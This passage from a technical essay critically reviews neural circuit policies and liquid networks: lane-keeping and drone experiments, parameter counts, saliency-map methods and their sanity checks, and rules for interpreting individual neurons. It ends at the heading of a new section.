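The researchers recorded about five hours of human driving around Boston, in dry, wet and snowy weather, and removed sections with lane changes, crossings or congestion. The network learned to predict the curvature of the path, which is one divided by the turning radius. Curvature can be calculated from the recordings by dividing the car's rate of turning by its speed. For example, a car that turns at 0.1 radians per second while travelling at 4.47 metres per second is on a curve with a radius of about 45 metres. Steering wheel angle would have been a worse target, because the angle a bend requires also depends on speed, tyres and road surface.

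The researchers set the learning rate 40 times higher for the controller than for the encoder. They weighted errors in bends more heavily than errors on straights, and drew dark and light stripes across the images to imitate tree shadows. They trained the recurrent networks on sequences of 16 frames, or about half a second.

For the offline test, the researchers divided the recordings into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this for every part. The table gives some of Hasani's results as squared errors, with standard deviations over the ten repetitions.

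| Controller | Neurons or units | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 19 | 0.43 ± 0.26 | 3.22 ± 3.92 |
| NCP, randomly wired | 19 | 2.12 ± 2.93 | 5.19 ± 5.43 |
| NCP, fully connected | 19 | 2.41 ± 3.44 | 5.18 ± 4.19 |
| LSTM | 19 | 0.16 ± 0.06 | 3.38 ± 4.48 |
| LSTM | 64 | 0.19 ± 0.05 | 3.17 ± 3.85 |
| CT-RNN | 19 | 0.44 ± 0.14 | 3.62 ± 4.35 |
| CT-RNN | 64 | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 3.43 ± 4.55 |
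| None (convolutional network only) | – | 1.41 ± 0.30 | 4.28 ± 4.63 |

The NCP and the 64-unit LSTM have almost the same error. Most of the spreads are larger than the errors, which Hasani attributes to large outliers. Part of the spread probably arises because some stretches of road are harder for every network, so the spreads don't rule out a real difference between two networks. Determining whether there is one would require comparing the networks on each stretch separately.

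The four-layer wiring seems to help considerably, since random and full wiring both raised the test error by about 60%. A fully connected network contains every connection in the sparse one, so it should fit the training data at least as well. But its training error is more than five times as high and varies enormously between repetitions, probably because some of the training runs failed. If so, the four-layer wiring mainly made LTC networks easier to train, which is useful but isn't evidence that the wiring matches the structure of driving.

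A later simulator study by Farsang and colleagues found a smaller effect. Full wiring raised the unweighted error of a 19-neuron LTC network from 0.173 to 0.200, and neither version crashed without noise or with mild noise. Wiring mattered much more for the 64-neuron CT-RNN. The fully connected version crashed in winter even without added noise, while the sparse version crashed only under heavy noise.

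The 19-unit LSTM's test error was only 5% higher than the NCP's, so on this task a designer could have built a 19-unit controller without LTC neurons or the four-layer plan. But the researchers did not test this LSTM on the road.

### The road test

A network with low error on recordings may still drive unsafely, because a real car's steering changes what its camera sees next. The researchers therefore tested four networks in a Toyota Prius on a private road: the NCP, the 64-unit LSTM, the 64-neuron CT-RNN and the convolutional network without a recurrent part. Each network steered the car around a lap at 4.47 metres per second (about 16 km/h). Each time the car left the road, a person steered it back and recorded a crash.

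Each network drove five laps with clean images and two at each of three noise levels. The random noise had a variance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. At the highest level, the standard deviation is 0.55, more than half the range from black to white. As the noise increased, the NCP kept the car on the road better than the other three networks. Hasani shows two places where the LSTM and the convolutional network crashed at the highest noise level while the NCP and CT-RNN kept driving.

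On recordings from this road, a different network, the LSTM, had the lowest validation error (3.70), followed by the CT-RNN (4.62), the NCP (5.09) and the convolutional network (6.44). Anyone choosing a controller by validation error alone would have picked the LSTM, which handled noise badly.

Hasani's explanation is that lane keeping needs only a short memory, and that an LSTM, which is built to remember for a long time, may learn spurious connections with the distant past. This fits poorly with the training, because a network cannot learn connections longer than the half-second sequences it is trained on. The LSTM's state may also have drifted, since the network ran for 16 frames at a time in training but for a whole lap on the road, and the researchers had to clip the state to keep it from growing without limit. The NCP presumably resists noise because its neurons' capacitance averages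 out rapid changes. Hasani suggests this cause in his discussion of the 2019 parking circuit, which still parked acceptably when the noise was as strong as the signal.

The road test has weaknesses. *Neural Circuit Policies*, the documentation the researchers published with their code, explains that the private road was narrower than public roads and had no lane markers, and that no network trained on public roads could drive on it. The researchers therefore trained all four networks on about 94 minutes of human driving recorded on the same private road. Hasani's conclusion that NCPs can control a car in "previously unseen environments" goes beyond this test, because the networks had been trained on that road. According to the documentation, the researchers also chose by hand which version of each network to test on the road, weighing low validation error against how well they expected it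 to generalise.

The test ran only two laps per noise level. It also compared a sparse 19-neuron network with two fully connected 64-neuron networks, so it cannot separate the effects of size, wiring and neuron type. The simulator study varied the wiring separately. Under heavy noise in summer, full wiring led to far more crashes than sparse wiring for the 64-neuron CT-RNN, but only a few more for the 19-neuron LTC network. Sparse wiring may therefore account for much of the robustness that the NCP as a whole seemed to show in the 2020 test.

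### How small the system is

Hasani's thesis lists the size of each part of the four systems. The totals below are sums of his figures.

| System | Convolutional parameters | Controller synapses | Controller parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 5,068,900 | – | – | 5,068,900 |
| LSTM, 64 units | 79,420 | 24,640 | 24,897 | 104,317 |
| CT-RNN, 64 neurons | 79,420 | 6,112 | 6,273 | 85,693 |
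| NCP, 19 neurons | 79,420 | 253 | 1,065 | 80,485 |

The NCP controller has about four parameters per synapse, as the LTC equation requires. These make up 1.3% of the system's parameters. The other 98.7% are in the encoder, and the claim that the neurons are readable does not apply to it.

Published descriptions of the system's size vary because they compare different things. Yale Scientific's *The Power of Simplicity* (2021) calls it 63 times smaller than the state of the art, which is the ratio between the convolutional network and the whole NCP system. IST Austria rounds this up to two orders of magnitude and gives the system 75,000 parameters, slightly fewer than in the thesis. Very little of this saving comes from the expressive neurons. The whole LSTM system is 49 times smaller than the convolutional network and only 30% larger than the NCP system, because all three recurrent systems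 replace the convolutional network's large final layers with a short list of features.

In the same announcement, Lechner says that NCPs are up to three orders of magnitude smaller than earlier models would allow. The table supports a ratio that large only if one compares the NCP controller alone with the entire convolutional network, which also processes the image.

For the controllers, the thesis text says that the NCP is 85 times sparser than the LSTM, but its table lists 24,640 synapses for the LSTM and 253 for the NCP, a ratio of 97 to 1. That ratio overstates the difference because the table counts every LSTM weight as a synapse but counts each NCP synapse once, even though it also has four parameters. A 64-unit LSTM with 32 inputs has 6,144 connections with four weights each. Counting either connections or parameters for both networks gives a ratio of 23 to 25. An analyst still has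 far less to read in the NCP, but the advantage is about a quarter of what the table's synapse counts suggest.

### Deciding on a size

If the inputs have names and a person can divide the task into steps, the 2019 rules are the better starting point. The number of neurons then follows from the number of measurements, triggers and actions, and the analyst begins with a hypothesis about every neuron. For camera images, the 2020 layout of 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron is a reasonable first attempt. Farsang and colleagues kept roughly the same proportions when they enlarged it to 64 neurons (42 interneurons, 21 command neurons and 1 motor neuron).

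The designer can then train several sizes and keep the smallest one that drives as well as the larger ones. The comparison should use driving tests, because validation error was a poor predictor of crashes in the 2020 experiments. It should also include a small LSTM or CT-RNN, since 19 units of either kind came close to the NCP in offline tests. Because the program draws the wiring at random, each size needs several draws. Interneuron 3 in one draw is unrelated to interneuron 3 in the next, so an explanation of one trained controller does not carry over to another.

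*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation (2022)* describes compact networks as easier to interpret "by nature", because they have fewer neurons. This is a plausible starting assumption, which the paper goes on to study formally. The benefit is clearest in experiments on the network. Silencing each neuron in turn takes 19 tests in the small controller and 64 in the larger one. Silencing every pair, which is necessary when one neuron can take over the function of another, takes 171 tests in the small controller and 2,016 in the larger one.

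The number of synapses also matters, and the number of neurons does not determine it. The 19-neuron LTC controller in the simulator study has 444 synapses with sparse wiring and 1,577 with full wiring. Removing connections can therefore save an analyst more work than removing neurons.

More neurons can still be the better choice. The sparse CT-RNN with 64 neurons had the lowest unweighted error in the simulator study, 0.163. It also has 1,700 synapses, almost four times as many as the sparse LTC network. Farsang and colleagues expect the larger network to be less interpretable, and Farsang and Grosu later found that enlarging gated networks lowered their interpretability scores. But if a network is too small, a single neuron may have to do several jobs. If one command neuron tracks both the curve of the road and the car's distance from the middle of the lane, an analyst cannot tell from its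 voltage alone which of the two has changed. A second neuron might separate them, as the parking circuit does with its 39 neurons, and the larger network would then be easier to read.

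## Tracing a decision back to the input

The driving controller receives 32 unnamed features, so an analyst who fully understood its 19 neurons still wouldn't know what on the road made the car turn. The analyst would also have to trace the features back through the encoder to the camera image. The Vienna and MIT researchers did this with saliency maps, pictures that mark the pixels thought to have mattered for an output. They computed the maps with VisualBackProp, which Bojarski, Firner and colleagues introduced in *VisualBackProp* (2016) as a tool for debugging networks that steer cars.

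### How VisualBackProp works

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of feature maps, one per filter. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each place in the image. The network sets negative responses to zero. Deep layers have coarse grids but should have discarded most of what is irrelevant to the output, while shallow layers have fine grids full of irrelevant detail. VisualBackProp combines the two:

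1. Average the feature maps within each layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
2. Scale the deepest grid up to the size of the grid before it, by spreading each number over the patch that its filter covered.
3. Multiply the two grids cell by cell.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the result until it reaches the size of the image, then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose that an image has 8 by 8 pixels and the network has two layers, whose filters cover patches of 2 by 2 without overlapping. The first layer's grid is then 4 by 4 and the second layer's is 2 by 2. If the second layer has two feature maps, $P$ and $Q$, their average is

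$$\tfrac12\left[\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Scaling up copies each of these numbers into a block of four cells. Multiplying by the first layer's average grid gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\1&1&3&3\\1&1&3&3\end{pmatrix}\odot\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0&1\\0&1&0&2\\0&1&2&0\\0&0&2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&2\\0&1&6&0\\0&0&6&3\end{pmatrix}$$

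Dividing by 6 and spreading each cell over its 2 by 2 pixels completes the map. The first layer responds strongly in the top left corner, but the map is black there because the second layer does not respond. Where the first layer has a 2 on the right side, the map has 0.33 in the upper half and 1 in the lower half.

With this method, Bojarski and colleagues computed each map in 2 milliseconds, compared with 25 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that traces the output backwards through the network. As the network trained on road videos, lane markings gradually became brighter in the maps. When the left marking vanished between two frames, the bright region moved to the right marking. In one sharp turn, the network's steering wheel angle was off by more than 20 degrees, and the map highlighted a poor cue, which is a useful hint for debugging.

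The VisualBackProp paper defines a pixel's contribution as a sum over all paths from that pixel to the last convolutional layer, weighting each path by the connections along it. It proves that VisualBackProp computes a similar sum that includes the neurons' activity but omits the connection weights, and argues that the difference is small when filters are small. But without the weights, a neuron that suppresses another in the next layer brightens VisualBackProp's map just as an excitatory one does, provided that both are active.

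### Maps of the four driving networks

Hasani computed maps for all four networks in the 2020 road test. The NCP's maps were brightest around the road's horizon. The LSTM's maps usually highlighted the roadsides and changed with the lighting. The CT-RNN's maps were inconsistent and depended even more on the lighting. The plain convolutional network's maps highlighted the roadsides and left the road itself dark. Hasani concluded that only the NCP had learned the desirable causal structure of lane keeping, which he takes to be steering by the horizon.

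The horizon isn't obviously the right feature to steer by. The test road had no lane markers, so the car had to stay between the road's edges, and a network that steers by them may be using a valid cause. MIT CSAIL's *These neural networks know what they're doing* (2021) describes the NCP's maps as covering both the horizon and the borders of the road, which makes the contrast with the LSTM less sharp.

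The recurrent networks all had the same encoder layout, so Hasani could compare how training with different controllers shaped those layers. But the NCP's encoder also had a learning rate 20 times lower than the other encoders, and the NCP trained for 55 passes through the data, compared with 34 for the CT-RNN and 12 for the LSTM. Slower and longer training might change the maps regardless of the controller.

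Hasani also measured how much noise changed the maps, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of image quality. It compares two images $x$ and $y$ by their brightness, contrast and pattern. With Hasani's settings, the three comparisons combine into

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is an image's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two. The constants $C_1\approx 6.5$ and $C_2\approx 58.5$ keep the fraction stable for very dark or uniform images, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Identical images score 1. Two maps with the same mean and a standard deviation of 40 each score 0.51 if their pixels have a correlation of 0.5.

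Hasani compared the maps of 200 clean frames with the maps of the same frames after adding noise. The NCP's maps stayed the most similar at every noise level. This is consistent with the NCP's good driving under noise, but the index measures only whether a map is stable, so an encoder that highlighted the same patch of sky in every frame would score 1. Safe driving also did not always go with stable maps in Hasani's own examples. The CT-RNN's maps were inconsistent, but it kept driving at the two places where the LSTM and the convolutional network crashed.

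### The claim that liquid networks learn causes

A network trained to stay in its lane might learn to follow the bushes beside the road, and then fail where the bushes end. The researchers took the 2020 maps as a sign that liquid networks avoid such mistakes. Hasani told MIT CSAIL in 2021, "That was a cool observation, but we didn't quantify it." In *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks* (2021), Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues therefore looked for a mathematical reason.

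They found one in dynamic causal models, which neuroscientists use to infer how brain regions influence each other. In its simplest form, with a state $x$ and an input $I$, such a model is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=(A+IB)\,x+CI$$

$A$ describes how the parts of the system affect each other, $C$ how the input drives them directly, and $B$ how the input changes the connections between them. A model with $B$ and $C$ can represent interventions, which are changes that someone makes to the system from outside. Vorbach and colleagues show that the LTC equation has a unique solution and that $B$ and $C$ follow from its weights. They conclude that an LTC network is a dynamic causal model. A neural ODE whose equation contains no input has neither $B$ nor $C$, so it is not a dynamic causal model.

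The test is too easy to support the conclusion. Take an ordinary CT-RNN neuron with bias $b$, a connection $w_r$ to itself and an input weight $w$. The same calculation gives

$$B=\frac{w_r\,w\,\varphi''(b)}{\tau}$$

where $\varphi''$ is the curvature of the neuron's fixed curve. For the logistic curve this is zero only if $b$ or one of the weights is zero. An ordinary CT-RNN therefore has the same kind of coefficients, although the researchers regard its driving maps as a failure to learn the right causes. Nor does having $B$ and $C$ determine what a network learns from its data. An LTC network that steers by the bushes obeys the same equation as one that steers by the road.

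### Drones in simulation

The experiments support the claim better than the proof does. Vorbach and colleagues trained networks to fly drones in a photorealistic simulator using only camera images. The tasks were to fly to a red cube, chase a moving marker, or follow a series of markers. The networks learned from recorded flights in clear weather, then flew 50 times in each condition. The success rates below come from *Causal navigation by continuous-time neural networks*. The ODE-RNN combines a recurrent network with a neural ODE, and the CT-GRU is a continuous-time version of the GRU.

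| Network | Cube, clear | Cube, light rain | Cube, heavy rain | Chase, clear | Chase, fog | Series of markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 48% | 52% | 60% | 78% | 52% | 30% |
| LSTM | 24% | 22% | 4% | 66% | 62% | 2% |
| ODE-RNN | 18% | 18% | 2% | 52% | 42% | 4% |
| CT-GRU | 40% | 60% | 32% | 38% | 36% | 0% |
| Convolutional only | 36% | 32% | 2% | 50% | 42% | 0% |

The NCP had the highest rate in eight of the ten conditions tested, including the three hardest (heavy rain in both tasks, and the series of markers). Small differences mean little with 50 flights. The NCP did better in heavy rain than in clear weather, which is probably due to chance, and its four-flight lead over the CT-GRU in clear weather may be too. Its lead in heavy rain and on the series of markers is too large to dismiss as chance.

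The cube was bright in the NCP's saliency maps but not in the other networks' maps. Vorbach and colleagues read this as evidence that only the NCP had learned the cause of the correct flight path. But the CT-GRU reached the randomly placed cube in 60% of the flights in light rain, which seems hard to do without using the cube's position in the image. Either the published maps are unrepresentative of these flights or VisualBackProp missed what the CT-GRU was using. If VisualBackProp can miss a cue that a network depends on, a dark region in a map is weak evidence that the network ignores that region.

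### Drones outdoors

Two years later the MIT group repeated the idea with a real quadrotor. In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) trained six networks on a human pilot's flights in a wood. Each network then had to fly the drone to a red camping chair about 10 metres away. A flight succeeded if the drone came within 2 metres and kept the chair in the centre of the frame for 10 seconds. The researchers tested each network 40 times in each of four places. One of these, a brick patio, also contained other chairs, some of them red.

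| Network | Training wood | Another part of the wood | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| Temporal convolution | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the drone started 20 metres from the chair, twice the training distance, the CfC network succeeded in nine of ten flights and the NCP in five. The only other success was one flight by the ODE-RNN.

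These flights test causality better than any map, because the researchers changed the scenery but not the target. A network that had learned to steer by the trees should fail on a lawn beside a building. The CfC network performed almost as well there, so it presumably relied on the chair. When the researchers turned the chair by 90 degrees, the LSTM's success rate fell by half, the NCP's by about 40%, and the CfC's by only 10%. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2025) went further by training liquid networks in a single simulated indoor scene and then using them to fly drones from target to target outdoors.

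The results don't fit the theory as well. Chahine and colleagues say only liquid networks have this robustness, but on the lawn the LSTM did slightly better than the NCP. The CfC was the most robust network, but its trained form replaces the LTC equation that the 2021 proof analyses. Both liquid networks also had sparse four-layer wiring, which may explain part of their advantage, since sparse wiring reduced crashes in the lane-keeping simulations. The 40 flights repeatedly tested one final model per design, so they cannot show how much the result would vary if the researchers trained the same design again.

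Chahine and colleagues also used the saliency maps to help guide drones through a course with three chairs. Their program searched each map for a large bright patch and, once it was big enough, made the drone climb and look for the next chair. The CfC network completed 14 of 20 runs. The program could work only if the bright patch usually lay on the chair, so the CfC encoder's maps contain information about the target's position.

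The maps do not show whether the controller used that information. Chahine and colleagues describe two flights in which the LSTM's encoder highlighted the chair but the drone flew elsewhere. They suspect a mismatch between the encoder's features and what the LSTM had learned to do with them. They also found that varying the brightness, contrast and colours of the training images greatly improved every network's maps, but did not make every network fly well in new places.

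### Why the map omits the controller

VisualBackProp starts at the last convolutional layer, so nothing after that layer can affect the map. Suppose the controller in the worked example uses only feature map $Q$. A map built from $Q$ alone would be black in the whole upper half, and the cell with a value of 0.17 in the lower left quarter would rise to 0.5. VisualBackProp would still give the original map, because it averages $P$ and $Q$ regardless of how the controller uses them. It would also give the same map if the controller steered left instead of right.

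*Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) raises this objection about conventional networks, where fully connected layers follow the convolutions. About 98% of the parameters in the road test's plain convolutional network are in those later layers, based on the layer sizes in Hasani's thesis. In the NCP, the map omits the 19 neurons and the small layers that condense the last feature maps into 32 features.

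The hidden state is the most important omission. The encoder processes one frame at a time, so the same frame always produces the same map, even when a different hidden state leads to a different steering command.

Comparing maps can still show how each controller influenced its encoder during training, if the rest of the training was the same. Hasani describes this use in his thesis, and it is more modest than finding the reason for a steering command.

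### Checking a saliency map

A saliency map can look convincing even if it depends little on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. One replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the new maps with the original. The other compares the network's maps with those of a second network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. If the maps hardly change in either test, they cannot explain what the network learned.

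Several popular methods failed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which traces only positive influences backwards, stayed the same when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, did respond to the weights. For some other methods, the result depended on how the maps were compared. After several rounds of randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible and SSIM stayed fairly high, but the signs of the values no longer agreed with the original. This is another reason to be cautious about SSIM, since VisualBackProp's maps have no signs to compare.

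No experiment is needed to show that VisualBackProp would fail the first stage of the weight test, because randomising all 19 neurons leaves its map unchanged. The stages that randomise the encoder need an experiment. Untrained filters also respond to edges, and a road scene has strong edges at the horizon and the roadsides, so an untrained encoder may well produce a plausible map. Bojarski and colleagues showed that their maps changed during training, which suggests that the weights have some effect.

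A user of such maps should therefore first compare them with maps from an untrained encoder and with the output of an edge detector. Only the differences can be due to training. The user should then cover the bright region with ordinary road texture, measure how much the steering command changes, and repeat the test with a dark region of equal size. If covering the dark region changes the steering more, the map is misleading. To include the controller, the user can compute the gradient of the steering command with respect to the pixels, with the hidden state fixed at its recorded value. This takes little computation for a small network, but it describes only the effect of very small changes. Comparing controllers also requires several training runs of each, with the same encoder settings.

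Researchers still use the weight test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) presents it as a remedy for methods that score well on other measures but do not depend on the model. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) report that their maps change considerably when the weights are randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees, but the test cannot show this, because a map that depends on the weights may still mark the wrong pixels.

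The result of the test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) constructed pictures with two objects and trained networks to classify only one of them, so that the correct region was known in advance. Guided backpropagation passed under these conditions. An experimenter could apply the same idea in a driving simulator by adding a coloured post at the roadside, then training one network on roads where the post signals the next bend and another on roads where it means nothing. A useful map should highlight the post only for the first network.

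## Working out what each neuron does

A saliency map covers only the encoder. To find out what the controller does with the encoder's features, an analyst has to record the controller's neurons during a run and compare each recording with what the car or robot was doing at the time. Hasani and his colleagues first did this in 2018 with the robot that parked itself using the worm's tap-withdrawal circuit.

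### The parking robot of 2018

The tap-withdrawal circuit has 11 neurons and 28 synapses, counting one motor neuron for moving forwards and one for moving backwards. The parking version is slightly larger because it has separate motor neurons for turning left, turning right and moving forwards. Four sensory neurons receive the robot's measurements, the interneurons AVD, PVC and DVA process them, and the command neurons AVA and AVB drive the motor neurons. The researchers trained the parking circuit in a simulator that gave the robot a series of checkpoints with deadlines. At each deadline, the robot lost points in proportion to its distance from the checkpoint. The path was always forwards, left, forwards, right, forwards, stop. The researchers then moved the trained circuit to a real wheeled robot, which parked reasonably well.

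The worm's wiring seems to help with control. Hasani compared it with randomly wired circuits of the same size, averaging the scores from ten training runs each, including failed runs. The worm's circuit averaged 866 at balancing a pendulum, compared with 138 for the random circuits. The averages were 92 and 54 for the car on the hill, and 2,891 and 1,743 for a simulated running animal. The running animal has 17 measurements, too many for four sensory neurons, so Hasani added a layer that compresses them into two weighted sums. That made the circuit harder to interpret, because its sensory neurons no longer received quantities with simple names.

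*Re-purposing Compact Neuronal Circuit Policies to Govern Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018) shows the parking path once for each neuron, coloured by that neuron's activity. The drawings match the roles that Lechner and colleagues had already given AVA and AVB. AVA is active together with RGT, the motor neuron for turning right, and AVB together with LFT, the one for turning left. Lechner and colleagues had also described how the start signal reaches AVM, AVB starts a left turn while the robot moves forwards, and AVA later takes over. PVC and DVA combine signals from the sensors and the rest of the circuit into a command for AVB.

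The designers set part of this division of labour by assigning the robot's actions to the motor neurons so that AVA drives the neurons for turning right and moving forwards, and AVB drives those for turning left and moving forwards. AVA's activity in right turns is therefore expected. The drawings are more informative about AVD, PVC and DVA, whose roles the designers did not choose.

The researchers also plotted the range of each neuron's time constant during parking. PVC and AVA had much wider ranges than the other neurons, which Hasani and colleagues attribute to their part in switching between phases of the manoeuvre. The equation suggests a more modest interpretation, that a neuron with a wide range has inputs that vary and are strong compared with its leak. For example, a neuron with a capacitance of 0.5 farads and a leak conductance of 0.5 siemens, both within the researchers' limits,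 has a time constant of 1 second when its synapses are closed and 0.2 seconds when one opens to 2 siemens. A wide range doesn't show that the neuron influences the motor neurons, because that depends on its outgoing synapses.

### The slope-histogram rule

Drawings leave the judgement to the viewer, so Hasani and colleagues also defined a rule for labelling neurons. It compares a neuron with a motor neuron as follows:

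1. Plot the neuron's voltage against the motor neuron's voltage, with one point per time step.
2. Calculate the slope between each point and the next. The slope is positive if both voltages moved in the same direction and negative if they moved in opposite directions.
3. Convert each slope to an angle between −90 and 90 degrees and draw a histogram of the angles.
4. Count the positive angles, $P$, and the negative angles, $N$, and choose a label.

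If AVA rises by 2 millivolts while RGT rises by 1, for example, the slope is 0.5 and the angle is about 27 degrees. The printed rule for choosing the label is

$$\text{helping if } P > \tfrac12 N, \qquad \text{opposing if } N > \tfrac12 P, \qquad \text{otherwise switching}$$

where a switching neuron helps in some phases and opposes in others.

The rule contradicts itself because it can label the same neuron both helping and opposing. A neuron with 60 positive slopes ($P$) and 40 negative slopes ($N$) counts as helping because 60 is more than half of 40, and as opposing because 40 is more than half of 60. Both labels apply whenever positive slopes make up between a third and two thirds of the total. The switching label never applies to a neuron with any positive or negative slopes, because $P$ and $N$ can each be at most half of the other only if both are zero.

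The rule is consistent if it means that a neuron is helping when $P$ is more than twice $N$, opposing when $N$ is more than twice $P$, and switching otherwise. The neuron with 60 positive and 40 negative slopes is then switching. Reading "half" as half of all the slopes would also remove the contradiction and make this neuron helping, but then only neurons with equal numbers of positive and negative slopes would be switching. Hasani and colleagues label some neurons as switching, so they cannot have applied the rule as printed. Hasani's thesis repeats the printed rule unchanged two years later.

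The table shows the published labels for RGT next to the roles that Lechner and colleagues describe.

| Neuron | Input or role | Label for the right-turn neuron |
|---|---|---|
| AVM | Start signal | Helping |
| PVD | First position coordinate | Opposing |
| PLM | Second position coordinate | Opposing |
| AVD | Higher voltage in right turns | Helping |
| PVC | Prepares commands for AVB | Opposing |
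| DVA | Prepares commands for AVB | Switching |
| AVA | Commands the right turn | Helping |
| AVB | Commands the left turn | Switching |

The labels for AVA, AVD and PVC agree with the described roles. Those for the sensory neurons need more care, because PVD and PLM only register where the robot is. If a coordinate grows steadily along the path, PVD's voltage rises at every step, and its label depends only on whether RGT spends more steps rising or falling. The label then reflects the shape of the parking path, and moving the right turn could change it even if the circuit stayed the same. AVM's label is also odd, since the start signal sets off a left turn first.

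The rule also ignores the size of each movement. If a neuron and RGT drift up together by a hundredth of a millivolt in 70 steps and move in opposite directions by a millivolt in the other 30, the neuron still counts as helping. An analyst could correct this by weighting each slope by the size of the movement.

Delays cause a subtler error. Suppose a neuron's voltage follows a smooth wave and is the only input to a motor neuron, which follows the same wave a little later. The two voltages move in the same direction more than two thirds of the time only if the delay is less than a sixth of a cycle. A simple motor neuron exceeds this delay when its time constant is longer than about 28% of the cycle, and the rule would then label its only input as switching. Lechner and colleagues observed that the motor neurons on the pendulum were slower than PVC, so this error is realistic. Shifting one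 recording in time before comparing the two would reduce it.

### The driving network, neuron by neuron

For the driving network of 2020, Hasani used the same kind of drawing. He coloured the test road once by each neuron's activity and once by what he calls its coupling sensitivity, which describes how its reaction speed changes. He printed the drawings for all the neurons and described five of them:

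- The motor neuron follows the main manoeuvres. It reacts more smoothly in bends and at a nearly constant speed on straights.
- Interneuron 1 is active in left turns and reacts faster there.
- Interneuron 2 quickly becomes more active in right turns.
- Command neuron 1 is active on straights and switches off in left turns.
- Command neuron 2 stays at low voltages and handles small corrections on straights.

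Hasani writes that such an interpretation is possible for every cell and that it opens the black box of neural networks for the first time. The five descriptions are useful hypotheses, and few people could produce anything similar from recordings of a network with thousands of units. But they are incomplete even as descriptions. For example, command neuron 1 is described as on in straights and off in left turns, but we aren't told what it does in right turns. A complete description should let someone predict the neuron's activity on a stretch of road they have not yet seen.

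The car drove laps of a single private road, where each bend has its own trees and lighting. A neuron that is active in a left bend may therefore be responding to the bend or to its surroundings. Driving the lap in the opposite direction would help tell these apart, because every left bend would become a right bend with roughly the same surroundings.

### One component for 92% of the activity

Hasani also summarised the activity of the whole network with principal component analysis. This method looks for the weighted sum of the neurons' activities that varies most during the drive, which is the first principal component. It then looks for the sum that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Hasani left out the steering output, so that the result would describe only the neurons behind it. The first component accounted for these shares of the variation:

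| Network | Share of the first component |
|---|---|
| NCP | 92% |
| Convolutional network | 83% |
| CT-RNN | 60% |
| LSTM | 51% |

In the NCP, the first component differed between bends and straights, and the second captured finer corrections. The other networks needed two or three components to reach 90%. Hasani concluded that the NCP had learned the basic manoeuvres of driving most concisely. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* similarly compares 64 LSTM cells with 13 NCP cells by plotting each cell's activity against the steering output.

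Whether 92% is good news depends on what the analyst wants to know. It means that one number per moment summarises most of what happens in the controller, which makes the network as a whole easier to describe. But it also suggests that the neurons largely repeat each other. If $n$ neurons vary equally and every pair has the correlation $r$, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

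For the 18 neurons other than the motor neuron, a share of 92% requires a correlation of about 0.92 in magnitude between every pair. Some of these correlations may be negative, as when one neuron's activity rises in left turns and another's falls, but a strong negative correlation makes two neurons as redundant as a positive one of the same size.

A clear division of labour between neurons would lower the first component's share of the variation. For example, a controller could have three neurons, one active only in left bends, one only on straights and one only in right bends. Each neuron's role would be obvious, but on a road with equal amounts of each, the first component would account for only 50% of the variation, slightly less than in the LSTM. Three neurons that all copied the steering command would reach 100%. The convolutional network's 83% is another reason not to treat a high share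 as a sign of clarity, because Hasani does not present that network as the second most interpretable of the four.

A single neuron can also produce a high share. Unless the analyst first rescales all the activities to the same variance, one neuron that varies 14 times as widely as each of the other 17 accounts for 92% of the total variance, even if no two neurons are correlated. Hasani's descriptions of the five neurons make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the possibility is a reason to report the correlations between neurons alongside the share.

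The evidence favours redundancy, with some real variety in the remaining 8%. Lane keeping at a constant speed is a simple task in which the curve of the road determines most of the steering, so a small controller may need little else. The task cannot be the only reason, because the LSTM and CT-RNN had much lower shares on the same road, though each had 64 units and so more room for other activity. The remaining 8% may still matter for safety, because the corrections that keep the car in the middle of the lane vary much less than the steering through a bend.

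*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* warns that when several neurons are jointly responsible for one behaviour, each neuron's response can be harder to interpret, even in a small network. It proposes that each neuron learn a distinct strategy for one part of the task. By this standard, a controller in which one component accounts for 60% of the activity could be easier to interpret than one in which it accounts for 92%, provided the rest of the activity is as easy to name.

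### Reading drone controllers

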